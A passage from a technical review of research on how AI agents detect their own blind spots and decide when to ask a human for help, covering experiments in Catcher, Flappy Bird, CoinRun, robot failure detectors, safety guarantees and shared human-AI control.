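A good classifier is only a means to fewer errors, so the papers also let the agent play with the oracle available. Whenever it reached a state above the threshold, it asked for the best action and took it. In Flappy Bird with a lenient oracle, the results were:

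| Agent | Reward | Share of decisions on which it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | −316 | 0% |
| Trained on reviewed demonstrations | −373 | 5% |
| Trained on demonstrations | −186 | 23% |
| Trained on corrections | −125 | 14% |
| Always asks | +12.7 | 100% |

With corrections, the agent recovered 58% of the difference between never asking and always asking, while asking 14% of the questions. This used the oracle's time efficiently, but the agent still lost more than the penalty for flying high once.

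### Why reviewing the demonstrations did harm

Reviewed demonstrations contain strictly better information than ordinary ones because the oracle has resolved every ambiguous mismatch, but they led to a lower reward than not asking at all. Ramakrishnan and colleagues attribute the lower reward to where the demonstrations take place.

In Catcher, the demonstrator moves away from a bad fruit while far from it, where the agent would have moved closer. Without a review, the agent treats this mismatch as a sign of a blind spot. When it later reaches a similar position, it asks the oracle for help and is told to move away, so it never gets near the fruit. The warning is technically a false alarm, since a lenient oracle would have accepted one step towards the fruit at that distance, but it is early enough to be useful.

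The review removes the false alarm. The agent then moves towards the fruit without asking and enters a region that has no labels because the demonstrator never went there. The classifier has no evidence that this region is dangerous, so the agent often keeps going. In Flappy Bird, the review similarly marks the opening positions as safe, so the agent flies high instead of asking.

The definition of an acceptable action probably contributes to the problem. The oracle's action values assume that the agent follows the best policy after that action. The lenient oracle therefore accepts one step towards a distant bad fruit, because an agent that then turns back loses little reward. In practice, the agent follows its simulator policy and takes another step in the same direction. Each step may be acceptable by this standard until the agent is too close to escape. If the agent will carry on alone,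 the oracle should also consider what it is likely to do next.

None of this explains why the agent, which had help with 5% of its decisions, did worse than one that never asked. That help may have come at the wrong moments and left the bird in worse positions, but the papers do not test this.

### Imperfect demonstrators and imperfect agents

The 2018 experiments assumed that the demonstrator always takes the best action and that the agent has learned the best policy for its simulator. In 2020, Ramakrishnan and colleagues relaxed both assumptions in Catcher. Their imperfect demonstrator picks at random among the acceptable actions, and their imperfect agent stops training early. With 50,000 labels, they obtained these results:

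| Demonstrator | Agent's simulator policy | Accuracy of aggregation | Reward | Share of decisions on which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action | Best | 0.48 | 44.9 | 29% |
| Any acceptable action | Best | 0.93 | −9.7 | 15% |
| Best action | Undertrained | 0.39 | 53.9 | 51% |
| Any acceptable action | Undertrained | 0.94 | 17.7 | 9% |

Aggregation was nearly twice as accurate when the demonstrator was imperfect. The Dawid–Skene algorithm receives no examples of true blind spots. It separates states into two groups with different mixtures of labels, and those groups need not be "safe" and "blind spot". When the demonstrator and the agent both play perfectly, their actions always match on the left half of the screen, but even safe states on the right produce some mismatches. The algorithm therefore separates the states without mismatches from all the others, and wrongly groups many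 safe states with the blind spots.

When a demonstrator varies among acceptable actions, mismatches appear on both sides of the screen. Safe states then resemble each other, while blind spots have a much higher share of mismatches, so the algorithm finds the right boundary. This takes a lot of data, and with few labels, varied demonstrations gave lower accuracy than perfect ones.

The reward nevertheless fell from 44.9 to −9.7, because the algorithm now underestimated the share of blind spots and so set a higher threshold, which made the agent ask about half as often. The agent with varied demonstrations still ranked states much better than the agent that had learned from perfect ones. The chance that it ranked a random blind spot above a random safe state was 0.96, compared with 0.60 for the other agent. When the researchers supplied the true share of blind spots, the agent with varied demonstrations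 also earned much more reward.

The true share of blind spots is unknown in practice, so one experiment tried a compromise in which the agent used a third of its labels on perfect demonstrations, to set the threshold, and the rest on varied ones, to find the blind spots. This brought a much higher reward than varied demonstrations alone. It worked because perfect demonstrations made the algorithm overestimate the share of blind spots, which made the agent cautious. In a different task, the estimate might be too low. Setting the threshold by how harmful an error would be does not depend on the estimate being wrong in a helpful direction.

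According to the 2020 paper's abstract, relaxing the two assumptions helped the models perform better. This is true of the aggregation, but the reward with both assumptions relaxed was 17.7, well below the original 44.9. The undertrained agent with a perfect demonstrator earned a high reward partly because an agent that is worse at chasing fruit is also worse at chasing bad fruit, so it starts from a higher reward even if it never asks. Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe this as an artefact of the game.

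### Labels for places the agent never reached

Corrections also leave some states unlabeled, because a good supervisor steps in before the agent reaches a dangerous state. If the agent later starts a game in one of those states, it won't have learned to ask for help.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues confirmed this by letting the agent collect labels without anyone stopping it. The resulting classifier led to much better play, but on a real road this would mean allowing the crashes. Their safe alternative uses the corrections to estimate the transitions between agent states. When the oracle marks an action as unacceptable, the method also applies that label to the states the agent would probably have reached in the next few steps. In Catcher, this worked about as well as letting the agent run into danger. In Flappy Bird, it brought the reward closer to that of an agent that always asks.

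The method may pass a label to a state that is safe, which makes the agent ask more often than it needs to. A larger problem is that the method predicts movement between merged states. If the agent cannot tell copper pipes from steel ones, it can only predict an average of what happens near both.

Another extension combines demonstrations with corrections. The agent started with 250 labels from demonstrations in Catcher, or 1,000 in Flappy Bird, and then received a growing number from corrections. The classifier improved considerably in Catcher, and the reward rose in both games. Adding corrections addresses the narrow coverage of demonstrations better than reviewing them does, because it provides labels from the states the agent tends to visit. But the Catcher experiment on reward also passed the correction labels forward, so it does not isolate the benefit of combining the two kinds of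 feedback.

### How much depends on the games

The method assumes that blind spots correlate with features the agent has, and both games are designed so that they do. In one, bad fruit falls only on the right half of the screen, and the agent knows where each fruit is. In the other, Flappy Bird, the danger comes from flying high, and the agent knows its height. Experiments on these games therefore don't show how quickly the method gets worse as the correlation weakens.

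The games also have few enough states that the same ones recur. If the states were camera images, the same one would almost never appear twice, so each would have a single label, and the aggregation step could not separate common, mild blind spots from rare, severe ones. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest grouping similar states first. This would give each group several labels, but it could also merge situations that call for different actions.

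The simulated oracle sees the true state and never makes mistakes, but a person who fails to notice the ambulance will accept driving on. A person may also mistakenly label an action in a safe state "unacceptable". If the algorithm assumes that safe states never receive that label, one such mistake makes it classify the state as a blind spot with certainty.

### When real people step in

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied how real people correct a robot. Eight people with remote-control experience supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks, and could take over at any time. The researchers recorded about 2,000 attempts and trained a reference policy for each task to estimate the value of every action.

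The study found that the value of the robot's current action relative to the best action was about the same whether or not the person was about to intervene. People tended to intervene after the robot had made no progress for a while. The study used held-out data to compare three rules for predicting interventions.

| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Step in at random, as often as people do | 0.08 | 0.08 |
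| Step in when the robot's action is much worse than the best one | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Step in when progress has stalled | 0.18 | 0.61 |

The middle rule closely resembles the simulated oracle in Catcher and Flappy Bird. Only about one in nine of its predicted interventions matched a real one. The rule based on progress did better but was still wrong most of the time, so neither rule predicts well when an individual will act.

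Silence from a supervisor is weak evidence that an action was acceptable, because the person may be waiting to see what happens. When a correction comes, it may follow the mistake by several steps, so the "unacceptable" label ends up on the wrong state. Passing labels forward would make this worse, and an algorithm for real corrections may need to pass some labels backward. Ramakrishnan and colleagues identified the delay as a problem for future work.

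The corrections were also unreliable. Depending on the participant and task, the person's action had a higher estimated value than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of cases, so an agent that treats every intervention as proof of its own error would often be wrong.

These findings may not apply fully to driving. The tasks involved handling objects on a table, where a bad action usually wastes time and rarely causes damage. According to the paper, participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they had been instructed to do this, the instructions partly determined the main result. A passenger who sees a car heading for a row of cones would probably step in before its progress stalled. Eight participants are also too few to show much about how much people differ. *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, a 2023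 paper on predicting robot errors from human interventions, used only one person per task and lists this as a limitation.

### Larger representations

Later work has applied similar ideas to robots with cameras, but it usually predicts errors in general, without trying to establish that a missing distinction caused them. In *When, Where, and What to Correct* (Singh, Caniot and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid robot stacked trays, inserted a marker into a groove and stacked cups. For each task, a person supervised 8 to 10 attempts and adjusted the arm's movements when necessary. A classifier then learned to predict when the person was about to step in, using the robot's joint positions, its planned action and its policy's internal representation of the camera image.

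The results again depended on which states the classifier was trained on. One version was trained on the states during a correction, when the person has already moved the arm somewhere it would not have gone by itself. When the robot later worked alone, this version gave no warning in any of 10 attempts. A version trained on the five states just before each correction gave a warning in all 10. Demonstrations in Catcher have a similar flaw, since they also label states the agent would not have reached on its own.

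On held-back data for the marker task, the classifier caught 17 of 36 corrections, so a warning in every attempt does not mean that the warnings came at the right moments. Its average precision was 0.137, compared with 0.037 for guessing, so false alarms outnumbered correct warnings at most thresholds. Even so, successful attempts across the three tasks rose from 12 of 36 to 27 of 36 when the robot responded to warnings with a small adjustment it had learned by trial and error, rather than by asking for help. Many of the original failures were slight misplacements, which could be execution noise rather than blind spots, and the classifier cannot distinguish the two.

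*SAFE* (2025) trains a failure detector on the internal features of vision-language-action models. It labels each whole attempt as a success or failure, rather than labeling every step, and tests the detector on tasks it has not seen. The paper finds that these features carry general information about whether an attempt is going well, which is a useful version of the assumption that errors correlate with something the agent registers. However, the robot has to fail during data collection, which is acceptable if the failure is a dropped cup but not if it is a road accident.

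Games with one hidden feature also don't show what happens when an agent has several blind spots. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) tested this in a series of image classifiers by planting one to three blind spots in each. A blind spot might be all the images with a particular combination of shapes, colours and textures. Four search methods found between 43% and 88% of the planted blind spots. All four did worse as the number of blind spots grew, and many of their failures came from merging several blind spots into one.

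Real blind spots may be harder to find than these, which the researchers planted by giving the chosen images wrong labels in training. Each classifier had to learn to distinguish those images to get them wrong. The best of the four methods searches the classifier's own representation, so it can use that distinction. If a car represents an ambulance as a white van, its representation has no such distinction to find.

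A detector can still respond to the consequences of an error. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which tests failure detection on real robots and on LIBERO-Plus, combines two signals. One works well when the arm makes rapid, jerky movements in unfamiliar situations. The other is better at catching a robot that repeats a failed action or falls back on a default movement that does not suit the scene. Neither requires the robot to represent what it has missed, but some of these symptoms appear only after the error has begun. A robot that keeps closing its gripper on an empty spot can still ask for help, but a car that has blocked an ambulance has already delayed it.

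## When the agent should ask for help

An agent should ask for help when the loss it expects from acting alone exceeds the price of a question. The price includes the helper's time, the delay and anything else the question costs. Let $x$ be the agent's state, $s$ the real state behind it, and $c$ the price. If the helper always supplies the best action, the agent should ask when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a Q(s,a)\mid x\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)\mid x\big] > c .$$

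The first term is the average reward of an agent that learns the right action for each real state. The second is the reward of the best single action for all the real states that look like $x$. The action values $Q$ should be those of the policy the agent will actually follow afterwards, which in Catcher was often poor.

The car that cannot tell ambulances from white vans gets a reward of 1 for the right action in either case, so asking yields $1-c$. If 1% of these vehicles are ambulances, the better action without asking averages −0.01, so asking is better when $c$ is below 1.01. If 5% are ambulances, that average falls to −0.90, and asking is better when $c$ is below 1.90.

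| Share of ambulances | Better blind action | Average reward | Ask if the price is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Drive on | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1% | Drive on | −0.01 | 1.01 |
| 1.94% | Either | −0.96 | 1.96 |
| 5% | Pull over | −0.90 | 1.90 |
| 75% | Pull over | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If asking carries a penalty of 0.5, the car should ask when the share is between about 0.5% and 75%. Above 75%, it should pull over without asking, because the answer would rarely change what it does.

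The rule depends on how often the agent errs in a state and the loss from each error, not on the probability that the state is a blind spot. Under the 2018 definition, a state is a blind spot if the agent errs in even one of the real states it represents. An engineer could therefore be certain that "white vehicle behind" is a blind spot even if only one such vehicle in 10,000 is an ambulance. The expected loss from driving on would then be about 0.01, much less than the 0.5 lost by asking for help.

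### Counting mistakes equally

Suppose the car has a classifier that relies on a feature correlated with being an ambulance, such as size. The car meets 1,000 white vehicles, ten of which are ambulances. Driving on in front of an ambulance loses 101 compared with the right action, and each question loses 0.5. The error counts for the two thresholds below are invented.

| Setting | Ambulances missed | Needless questions | Mistakes | Total loss |
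|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1,010 |
| High threshold | 5 | 4 | 9 | 509.5 |
| Low threshold | 1 | 200 | 201 | 205.5 |
| Always ask | 0 | 990 | 990 | 500 |

An engineer who counts a miss and a needless question as equally bad will choose the high threshold, because it makes the fewest mistakes. But the high threshold loses more than twice as much as the low one, and slightly more than asking every time. Choosing by F1 score gives the same result, since the high threshold scores 0.53 and the low one 0.08.

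With equal weights, the car asks only when an ambulance is more likely than not. With the real penalties, a car that would otherwise drive on should ask as soon as the probability exceeds $0.5/101$, or about 0.5%. This threshold works only if the probabilities are accurate, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues calibrate their classifier after training it on duplicated blind spots.

### What can trigger a question

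An agent needs a score that rises when it should ask for help. The score could come from a blind-spot model trained on an oracle's judgements, from the policy's uncertainty, from a measure of how unusual the input is, or from a detector that reads the policy's internal activations.

If the input lacks the feature that distinguishes an ambulance from a van that otherwise looks the same, none of these scores can separate the two. The car has to ask about all such vehicles or none of them, unless something else in its input tends to occur with ambulances.

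If the feature reaches the input but the policy ignores it, the result depends on where the trigger gets its information.

| Trigger | Feature missing from the input | Feature present but ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Learned blind-spot model | Detects correlates of past errors | Can learn the feature itself if it reads the raw input |
| Policy's uncertainty | Misses the distinction; may rise once things go wrong | Usually the same |
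| Novelty detection | Detects unusual surroundings, whether or not they matter | Can detect the feature in the raw input, along with many irrelevant changes |
| Activation-based detector | Detects correlates or early signs of failure | Detects the feature only if the activations retain a trace of it |

*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) describes an early system based on uncertainty. A language model proposes several next steps for a robot, and a statistical method called conformal prediction discards the unlikely ones. The robot acts if one option remains and asks for help if there are more. The system achieved a chosen success rate with 10–24% less help than the baselines needed. It suits ambiguous requests, such as "bring me the bowl" in a kitchen with two bowls. But a planner that sees only a white van would keep one option, driving on, and wouldn't ask.

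### The coin that the agent did not represent

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested several triggers for asking for help on an agent that ignores a visible feature. The agent has to reach a coin in the game CoinRun. The coin was always at the far right in training but could be anywhere in the test. The agent kept running right, often jumping over the coin. A second agent, trained on the test levels, supplied an action whenever the first one asked for help. The researchers ran each trigger on 1,000 levels and compared the triggers at equal rates of asking.

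They first tried five measures of uncertainty about the next action. The agent did better with each of them than it did alone, but it mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it met the coin, whose position in the middle of the level was the difference from training.

Novelty detection did somewhat better, particularly when it used the policy's internal representation of the image rather than the raw image, where the coin takes up only a few pixels. But asking for help at random moments did about as well as the best novelty detector and clearly better than the uncertainty measures. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests helped because many came early in the level, while the helper could still guide the agent to the coin.

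In the one-step car example, asking at random earns an average reward between those of always asking and never asking, so it can't beat the better of the two. It can perform best in CoinRun because the agent has many chances to ask, and the uncertainty measures lead it to ask at bad times.

To find out how much better a trigger could be, the researchers trained two on the test levels, with the helper present. One used the raw image and the other the agent's internal representation. The raw-image trigger asked for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The representation trigger asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often lay in the test levels. Both did far better than every practical method, so a correlate of the coin's location can be very useful to a trigger with the right training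 data.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, because a trigger might also fail when the information is present but hard to extract. Still, it suggests that the CoinRun agent's failure, the standard example of learning a wrong goal, is at least partly due to a blind spot in its representation.

### How far existing methods fall short

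*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 19 environments: three grid mazes, 11 video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. An agent masters an easy version of a task and then faces a harder or altered one. In the new version, it can hand control at any step to an expert it never met in training, and take control back later. Its score is the reward minus a penalty for each step under the expert's control, combined over a range of penalty sizes.

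An agent that has never made the relevant errors has no data for setting a threshold for asking for help. Danesh and colleagues therefore rehearse the test inside the training world, with a deliberately undertrained copy of the agent as the novice and the fully trained agent as the expert. In the test, the agent uses the threshold that worked best in the rehearsal. Methods chosen this way came first in 14 of the 19 environments. But a rehearsal in a simulator without ambulances would contain only errors from lack of practice, and a threshold that suits those errors might not suit errors caused by a missing distinction.

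The study compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies for deciding who acts. No method performed best in more than three environments, and asking for help at random again beat more sophisticated triggers in several. Simple measures of the policy's confidence significantly outperformed a novelty detector in ten environments.

To estimate the best possible score, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a trigger in the test environment with the expert available. On one robot task, packing pairs of objects into boxes, the weakest version of this trigger scored 0.83, which was 13.7% higher than the best practical method's 0.73. On the other four robot tasks, the gap ranged from 20.9% to 40.3%. Practical methods came close to the estimated best score in three environments, including a maze where the danger was lava.

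Danesh and colleagues then replaced parts of the practical methods to find the weak point. Choosing the threshold in the real test conditions, without the rehearsal, made little difference in most environments. Replacing the simple threshold rules with triggers from the privileged training improved results substantially in ten environments. They infer that a single threshold on a single score is too crude. They may be right, but the privileged triggers also had experience of the test environment and the expert, so the improvement may have come from better information rather than a richer rule. In 15 of 19 environments, the privileged triggers did better with the raw observation than with only the agent's internal features or action probabilities, which fits the CoinRun result.

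Language models that write software have a related weakness. *HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading coding agents solved 75–89% of tasks when they had all the information, but only 4–24% when they had to notice for themselves that the instructions were incomplete or ambiguous. The agents could use the missing detail once someone supplied it, so their representation was probably adequate. They lacked the judgement to ask, and the paper reports that reinforcement learning can close that gap.

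### Detectors that read a robot's activations

The detector in *SAFE* computes a failure score at each step from the policy's last internal layer. One version scores each step separately and adds up the scores, and another uses a small network with memory. Each takes less than a millisecond, so the robot doesn't have to slow down.

The researchers compared this detector with other triggers by ROC-AUC, the chance that a failed attempt gets a higher score than a successful one. Guessing gives 50%. These are averages over simulated tasks that were not in the detectors' training data:

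| Trigger | Best version's ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about each output token | 61.6% |
| Disagreement among ten sampled actions | 70.8% |
| Learned novelty detector | 71.0% |
| Distance from earlier successes and failures | 73.9% |
| Detector trained on activations | 78.0% |

The first figure covers only two of the four combinations of policy and benchmark, because the method doesn't apply to the others. The novelty detectors could also learn from examples of failure, which a pure novelty detector would not have. The trained detector did best on average but not in every case. For π0 on LIBERO, for example, disagreement about when to open and close the gripper was a slightly better signal.

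The researchers set the threshold by using conformal prediction on a separate set of successful attempts. An engineer chooses a rate $\alpha$, and the method sets a threshold for each moment of the task so that a new successful attempt stays below it throughout with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 10%, at most one successful attempt in ten should raise a false alarm. The guarantee doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses. For a car near ambulances, it would limit false alarms, which carry a penalty of 0.5, but not missed failures, which carry a penalty of 101.

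The guarantee also assumes that new attempts resemble those used for calibration. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when they don't. The researchers kept the same type of detector but expanded its training and calibration data with attempts that had extra objects in view, reworded instructions or both. The real-robot tests included new objects and tasks, clutter, different lighting and changed starting positions. The table gives F1 scores averaged over nine values of $\alpha$.

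| Policy | Warn every time | Original detector | With varied data |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

Varied data helped in every case, but for π0 on the real robot, both detectors scored lower than a rule that warns every time. Such a rule scores well on F1 when failures are common, and its score here implies that about 58% of attempts failed. A well-chosen $\alpha$ might also beat the average over all nine. Still, if a robot fails more than half the time and a failure is more than twice as bad as a question, asking every time is better than never asking, and a detector is only worth using if it does better than that.

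The added variation covers only changes that the researchers thought of. If no calibration attempt contains the deciding feature, and nothing in the activations responds to it, the detector can give a warning only after signs of failure appear. In the real-robot examples from *SAFE*, the warning came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

### A guarantee against catastrophe

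Asking for help can come with a mathematical guarantee, under fairly strong assumptions. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider an agent that faces $T$ situations in sequence. In each, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe in all $T$ situations. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance minus its own. The agent never observes the probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor.

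The main assumption is local generalization. If $\mu_t(x,y)$ is the probability that action $y$ avoids catastrophe in situation $x$ at time $t$, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

for some constant $L$. In words, copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in this one.

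This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent's rate of asking falls to zero, its regret can approach 1 in the worst case, which means almost certain catastrophe where the mentor would have been safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and $L=1$, a wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of 0.000025. An agent that has asked in only 1,000 sections has to guess in the other 9,000, so it is wrong in about 45% of all rounds. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000.

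The guarantee requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable. For one of the two notions of simplicity that Plaut and colleagues use, the situations must also not be concentrated too heavily on particular points. To limit the number of mistakes, the algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and updates the weights by asking the mentor at random now and then. Otherwise, it picks a policy according to the weights and looks up past situations in which it asked and the mentor gave the action this policy now proposes. If none of them is close to the current situation, it asks for help, which limits the harm from each mistake.

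As $T$ grows, the regret and the share of rounds with a question both approach zero, but possibly very slowly. With $n$ features, the bound on the share of rounds with a question shrinks as $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. After a million rounds, this factor is 0.10 with one feature and 0.72 with ten. The result therefore shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but it is little help in estimating how many questions a real robot would need.

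*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to Markov decision processes, in which an action can permanently change the situations the agent faces later. Both total regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps, even with infinitely many states.

The 2024 guarantee doesn't cover a feature that is missing from the input. It assumes that the mentor's policy is a function of the same $x$ that the agent receives, so the mentor always gives the same answer for the same input. But a driver who can see the ambulance would say "drive on" for a white van and "pull over" for the ambulance, even though the car's input is identical. After one answer about a van, the distance to the next white vehicle is zero, so the distance check no longer makes the car ask for help. The guarantee can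 apply if the markings are in the input but the car's old policy didn't use them, provided that the distance measure accounts for them.

### Late, busy and absent helpers

The decision rule assumes that the answer comes in time. If it does with probability $q$, and the car otherwise takes its better blind action, the maximum acceptable penalty for asking falls to $q$ times the earlier limit. At a 1% ambulance rate, a helper who answers in time 40% of the time is worth asking only if the penalty is less than 0.40. In Tempe, Uber's software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, so even an immediate alarm would have left the operator very little time to look up, understand the scene and brake.

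Waiting for an answer also has consequences. A robot arm can usually stop over a table while someone considers its question, but a car that stops in its lane to ask whether an ambulance is behind it may block the ambulance.

Each question is also a greater burden when many agents share a helper. Suppose 1,000 cars each meet ten white vehicles an hour and ask about all of them, and each answer takes 20 seconds. Answering would keep 56 people fully occupied, and if 1% of the vehicles were ambulances, 99 of every 100 questions would be about vans. Danesh and colleagues use a fixed penalty per step and acknowledge that the real burden varies with time and circumstances. A fleet could raise its threshold for asking as the queue grows, but it would then ask less just when many cars were in trouble at once, perhaps because of the same blind spot.

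Helpers can also be wrong, as the one in Michigan was about the school bus. If a helper gives the wrong answer for 10% of vans and 10% of ambulances, the price limit at a 1% ambulance rate falls from 1.01 to 0.71. It falls further if the errors are concentrated on ambulances.

When nobody is available to help, the agent needs a fallback. If the car can't tell an ambulance from a van, its better action depends on how common ambulances are, so no single fallback suits every road. In *ActFovea* (2026), a robot arm compares its camera images with its recent movements. If the images are out of date and it can't recover, it carries out a limited safe-stop procedure. It did so in time in every trial with a frozen camera image. The arm can detect this fault because a frozen image conflicts with its record of its movements. The car would have no reason to use its fallback, because an ambulance that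 looks like a van produces no such conflict.

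## Sharing control when the human has blind spots too

Asking a human for help is useful only if the human knows something the agent doesn't, and people have blind spots too. A driver who always pulls over for ambulances may have little experience of driving among large trucks. Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2019) therefore drop the assumption that the human has no blind spots. Their method estimates where the agent and the human are each likely to err, and at each step it gives control to whichever has the lower estimated risk.

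The agent trains in a simulator with cars and trucks but no ambulances. The human gives demonstrations in a part of the real world where they feel comfortable driving, which has ambulances but no trucks. The real world has both. Before either of them acts there, the system has the agent's policy and action values from the simulator, plus a limited number of demonstrations. It has no rewards from outside the simulator and no other information about the human.

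The agent can sense the features it needs but has learned to ignore some of them. Ramakrishnan's 2019 thesis, *Error discovery through human-AI collaboration*, calls this selective attention and assumes that the human has it too.

### Finding the features the agent ignored

The first step is to imitate the human. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability for each action, learns to predict the human's actions from everything the agent can sense. The method keeps only the features with nonzero weights, which should remove features such as tree colour that don't affect what the driver does.

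Some of the remaining features may duplicate what the agent already uses. To find these, the method combines the agent's features with the human's and leaves out each of the human's extra features in turn. If the best reduced set predicts the demonstrations as well as the full set, the method drops the feature missing from that reduced set and repeats the process. It stops when every further removal would lower accuracy. Any extra features that remain are the ones the agent is missing.

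Because the procedure removes one feature at a time, it can discard a feature that matters in combination with others, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that it kept enough features to perform well in their tests. In practice, it may be more likely to discard a rare feature, because accuracy counts every demonstrated action equally. If only two of 10,000 recorded actions depend on an ambulance, leaving out the ambulance feature may not measurably change accuracy.

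### Labelling two sets of blind spots

The second step needs examples of each party's blind spots, but nobody has labelled any. The method derives labels from action mismatches, using the imitation model to predict what the human would do.

| State comes from | Comparison | Agent's label | Human's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Human's predicted action is about as good as the agent's | Safe | Safe |
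| Simulator | Human's predicted action is much worse | Safe | Blind spot |
| Demonstrations | Actions match | Safe | Safe |
| Demonstrations | Actions differ and a missing feature is active | Blind spot | Safe |
| Demonstrations | Actions differ and no missing feature is active | Safe | Blind spot |

The method assumes the agent's policy is optimal in the simulator, so it can use the agent's action values there to measure how bad the human's choice would be. The demonstrations come without action values, so for them the method relies on the features missing from the agent's representation. If the driver pulls over where the agent would have driven on, and an ambulance is near, the method attributes the error to the agent. If none of the missing features is present, it attributes the error to the human. Errors attributed to the human include execution noise as well as real blind spots, because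 both are reasons to let the agent act.

The labels from the simulator have a weakness that the experiments could not reveal. The demonstrations never include a truck, so the imitation model will predict that the driver ignores trucks, whether or not the actual driver would. Someone with 20 years' experience who recorded demonstrations on quiet streets would get the same labels as someone who had never driven near a truck.

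### Estimating how common each kind is

Simulated states are easy to generate and demonstrations are scarce, so the raw data badly misrepresent how common each kind of blind spot is. Suppose 30% of 100,000 simulated states are human blind spots and 20% of 1,000 demonstrated states are agent blind spots. The classifiers' training data would then contain 30,000 human blind spots and only 200 agent blind spots.

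To correct this, let $\alpha_h$, $\alpha_a$ and $\alpha_n$ be the real-world shares of human blind spots, agent blind spots and situations that both can handle. The simulator is assumed to contain only human blind spots and situations safe for both, and the demonstrations only agent blind spots and situations safe for both. If each source shows its two kinds in realistic proportions, then

$$\frac{\alpha_h}{\alpha_h+\alpha_n}=0.3,\qquad \frac{\alpha_a}{\alpha_a+\alpha_n}=0.2,\qquad \alpha_a+\alpha_h+\alpha_n=1 .$$

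The first equation gives $\alpha_h = 0.429\,\alpha_n$ and the second gives $\alpha_a = 0.25\,\alpha_n$. The three shares add up to $1.679\,\alpha_n$, so $\alpha_n$ is about 60%, $\alpha_h$ about 26% and $\alpha_a$ about 15%. Human blind spots are then 1.7 times as common as agent blind spots, not 150 times.

The assumption of realistic proportions is easy to break, because engineers often fill simulators with difficult situations on purpose. If they added trucks until 60% of the simulated states were human blind spots, the estimated share of agent blind spots would fall from 15% to 9%, even though ambulances would be as common as before.

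The method resamples the labelled data to match the estimated shares and trains two random forests, one for the agent's blind spots and one for the human's. At every step in the real world, the agent acts if its estimated risk is no higher than the human's, and otherwise the human acts. This rule doesn't account for the size of the possible loss. If the agent has a 10% chance of an error that loses 101 points and the human has a 20% chance of one that loses 2, the agent acts, even though its expected loss is 10.1 points and the human's is 0.4. Ramakrishnan and colleagues chose the rule for its simplicity and mention alternatives, such as keeping the number of hand-offs low.

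### Tests with simulated humans

The researchers tested the method on a new version of Catcher and on a three-lane highway. In Catcher, the fruit varies in colour and size. The agent trains with red and blue fruit of one size, so it learns to ignore size. The human sees only blue fruit, in both sizes.

| | Small fruit | Large fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | In both training worlds | Only in the human's world, so a blind spot for the agent |
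| Red | Only in the agent's world, so a blind spot for the human | In neither world |

On the highway, the agent's blind spots are states with an ambulance nearby, and the human's are states with a truck nearby. The researchers compared the method with the agent alone, the human alone and a benchmark they call optimal hand-off. Optimal hand-off trains directly in the real world to learn whose policy should act in each state.

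In both tasks, the method earned almost as much reward as the benchmark, while the agent alone and the human alone earned much less. It also gave the agent more control than the benchmark did, because it handed control to the human mainly when a feature the agent had ignored was present. On the highway, reward fell as ambulances became more common. When several were around the car, both policies might propose unsafe actions, even if the classifiers had correctly identified the danger.

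Without feature selection, the red trees on the highway and the texture of the fruit in Catcher kept the human in control all the time, so the system performed no better than the human alone.

The researchers then made the simulated driver deviate at random from its own policy. As these errors became more frequent, the method's reward fell, but less than the alternatives' did. The method even beat the "optimal" benchmark, which relied on the driver too much because it had trained with one who made no random errors.

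The "humans" in these tests were programs trained by Q-learning in the demonstration world, so they had learned nothing about trucks or red fruit. They also took over instantly and, unlike the operator in Tempe, had no lapses in attention while the agent was in control. The results show that the method can divide control between two policies with different blind spots, but they don't show that it can find a real driver's blind spots.

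### When both have the same blind spot

The three shares in the estimate add up to one, so the estimate excludes situations that neither party can handle, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues state. Such situations could still arise, for example when a truck and an ambulance approach a car together. In Catcher, large red fruit is an obvious candidate.

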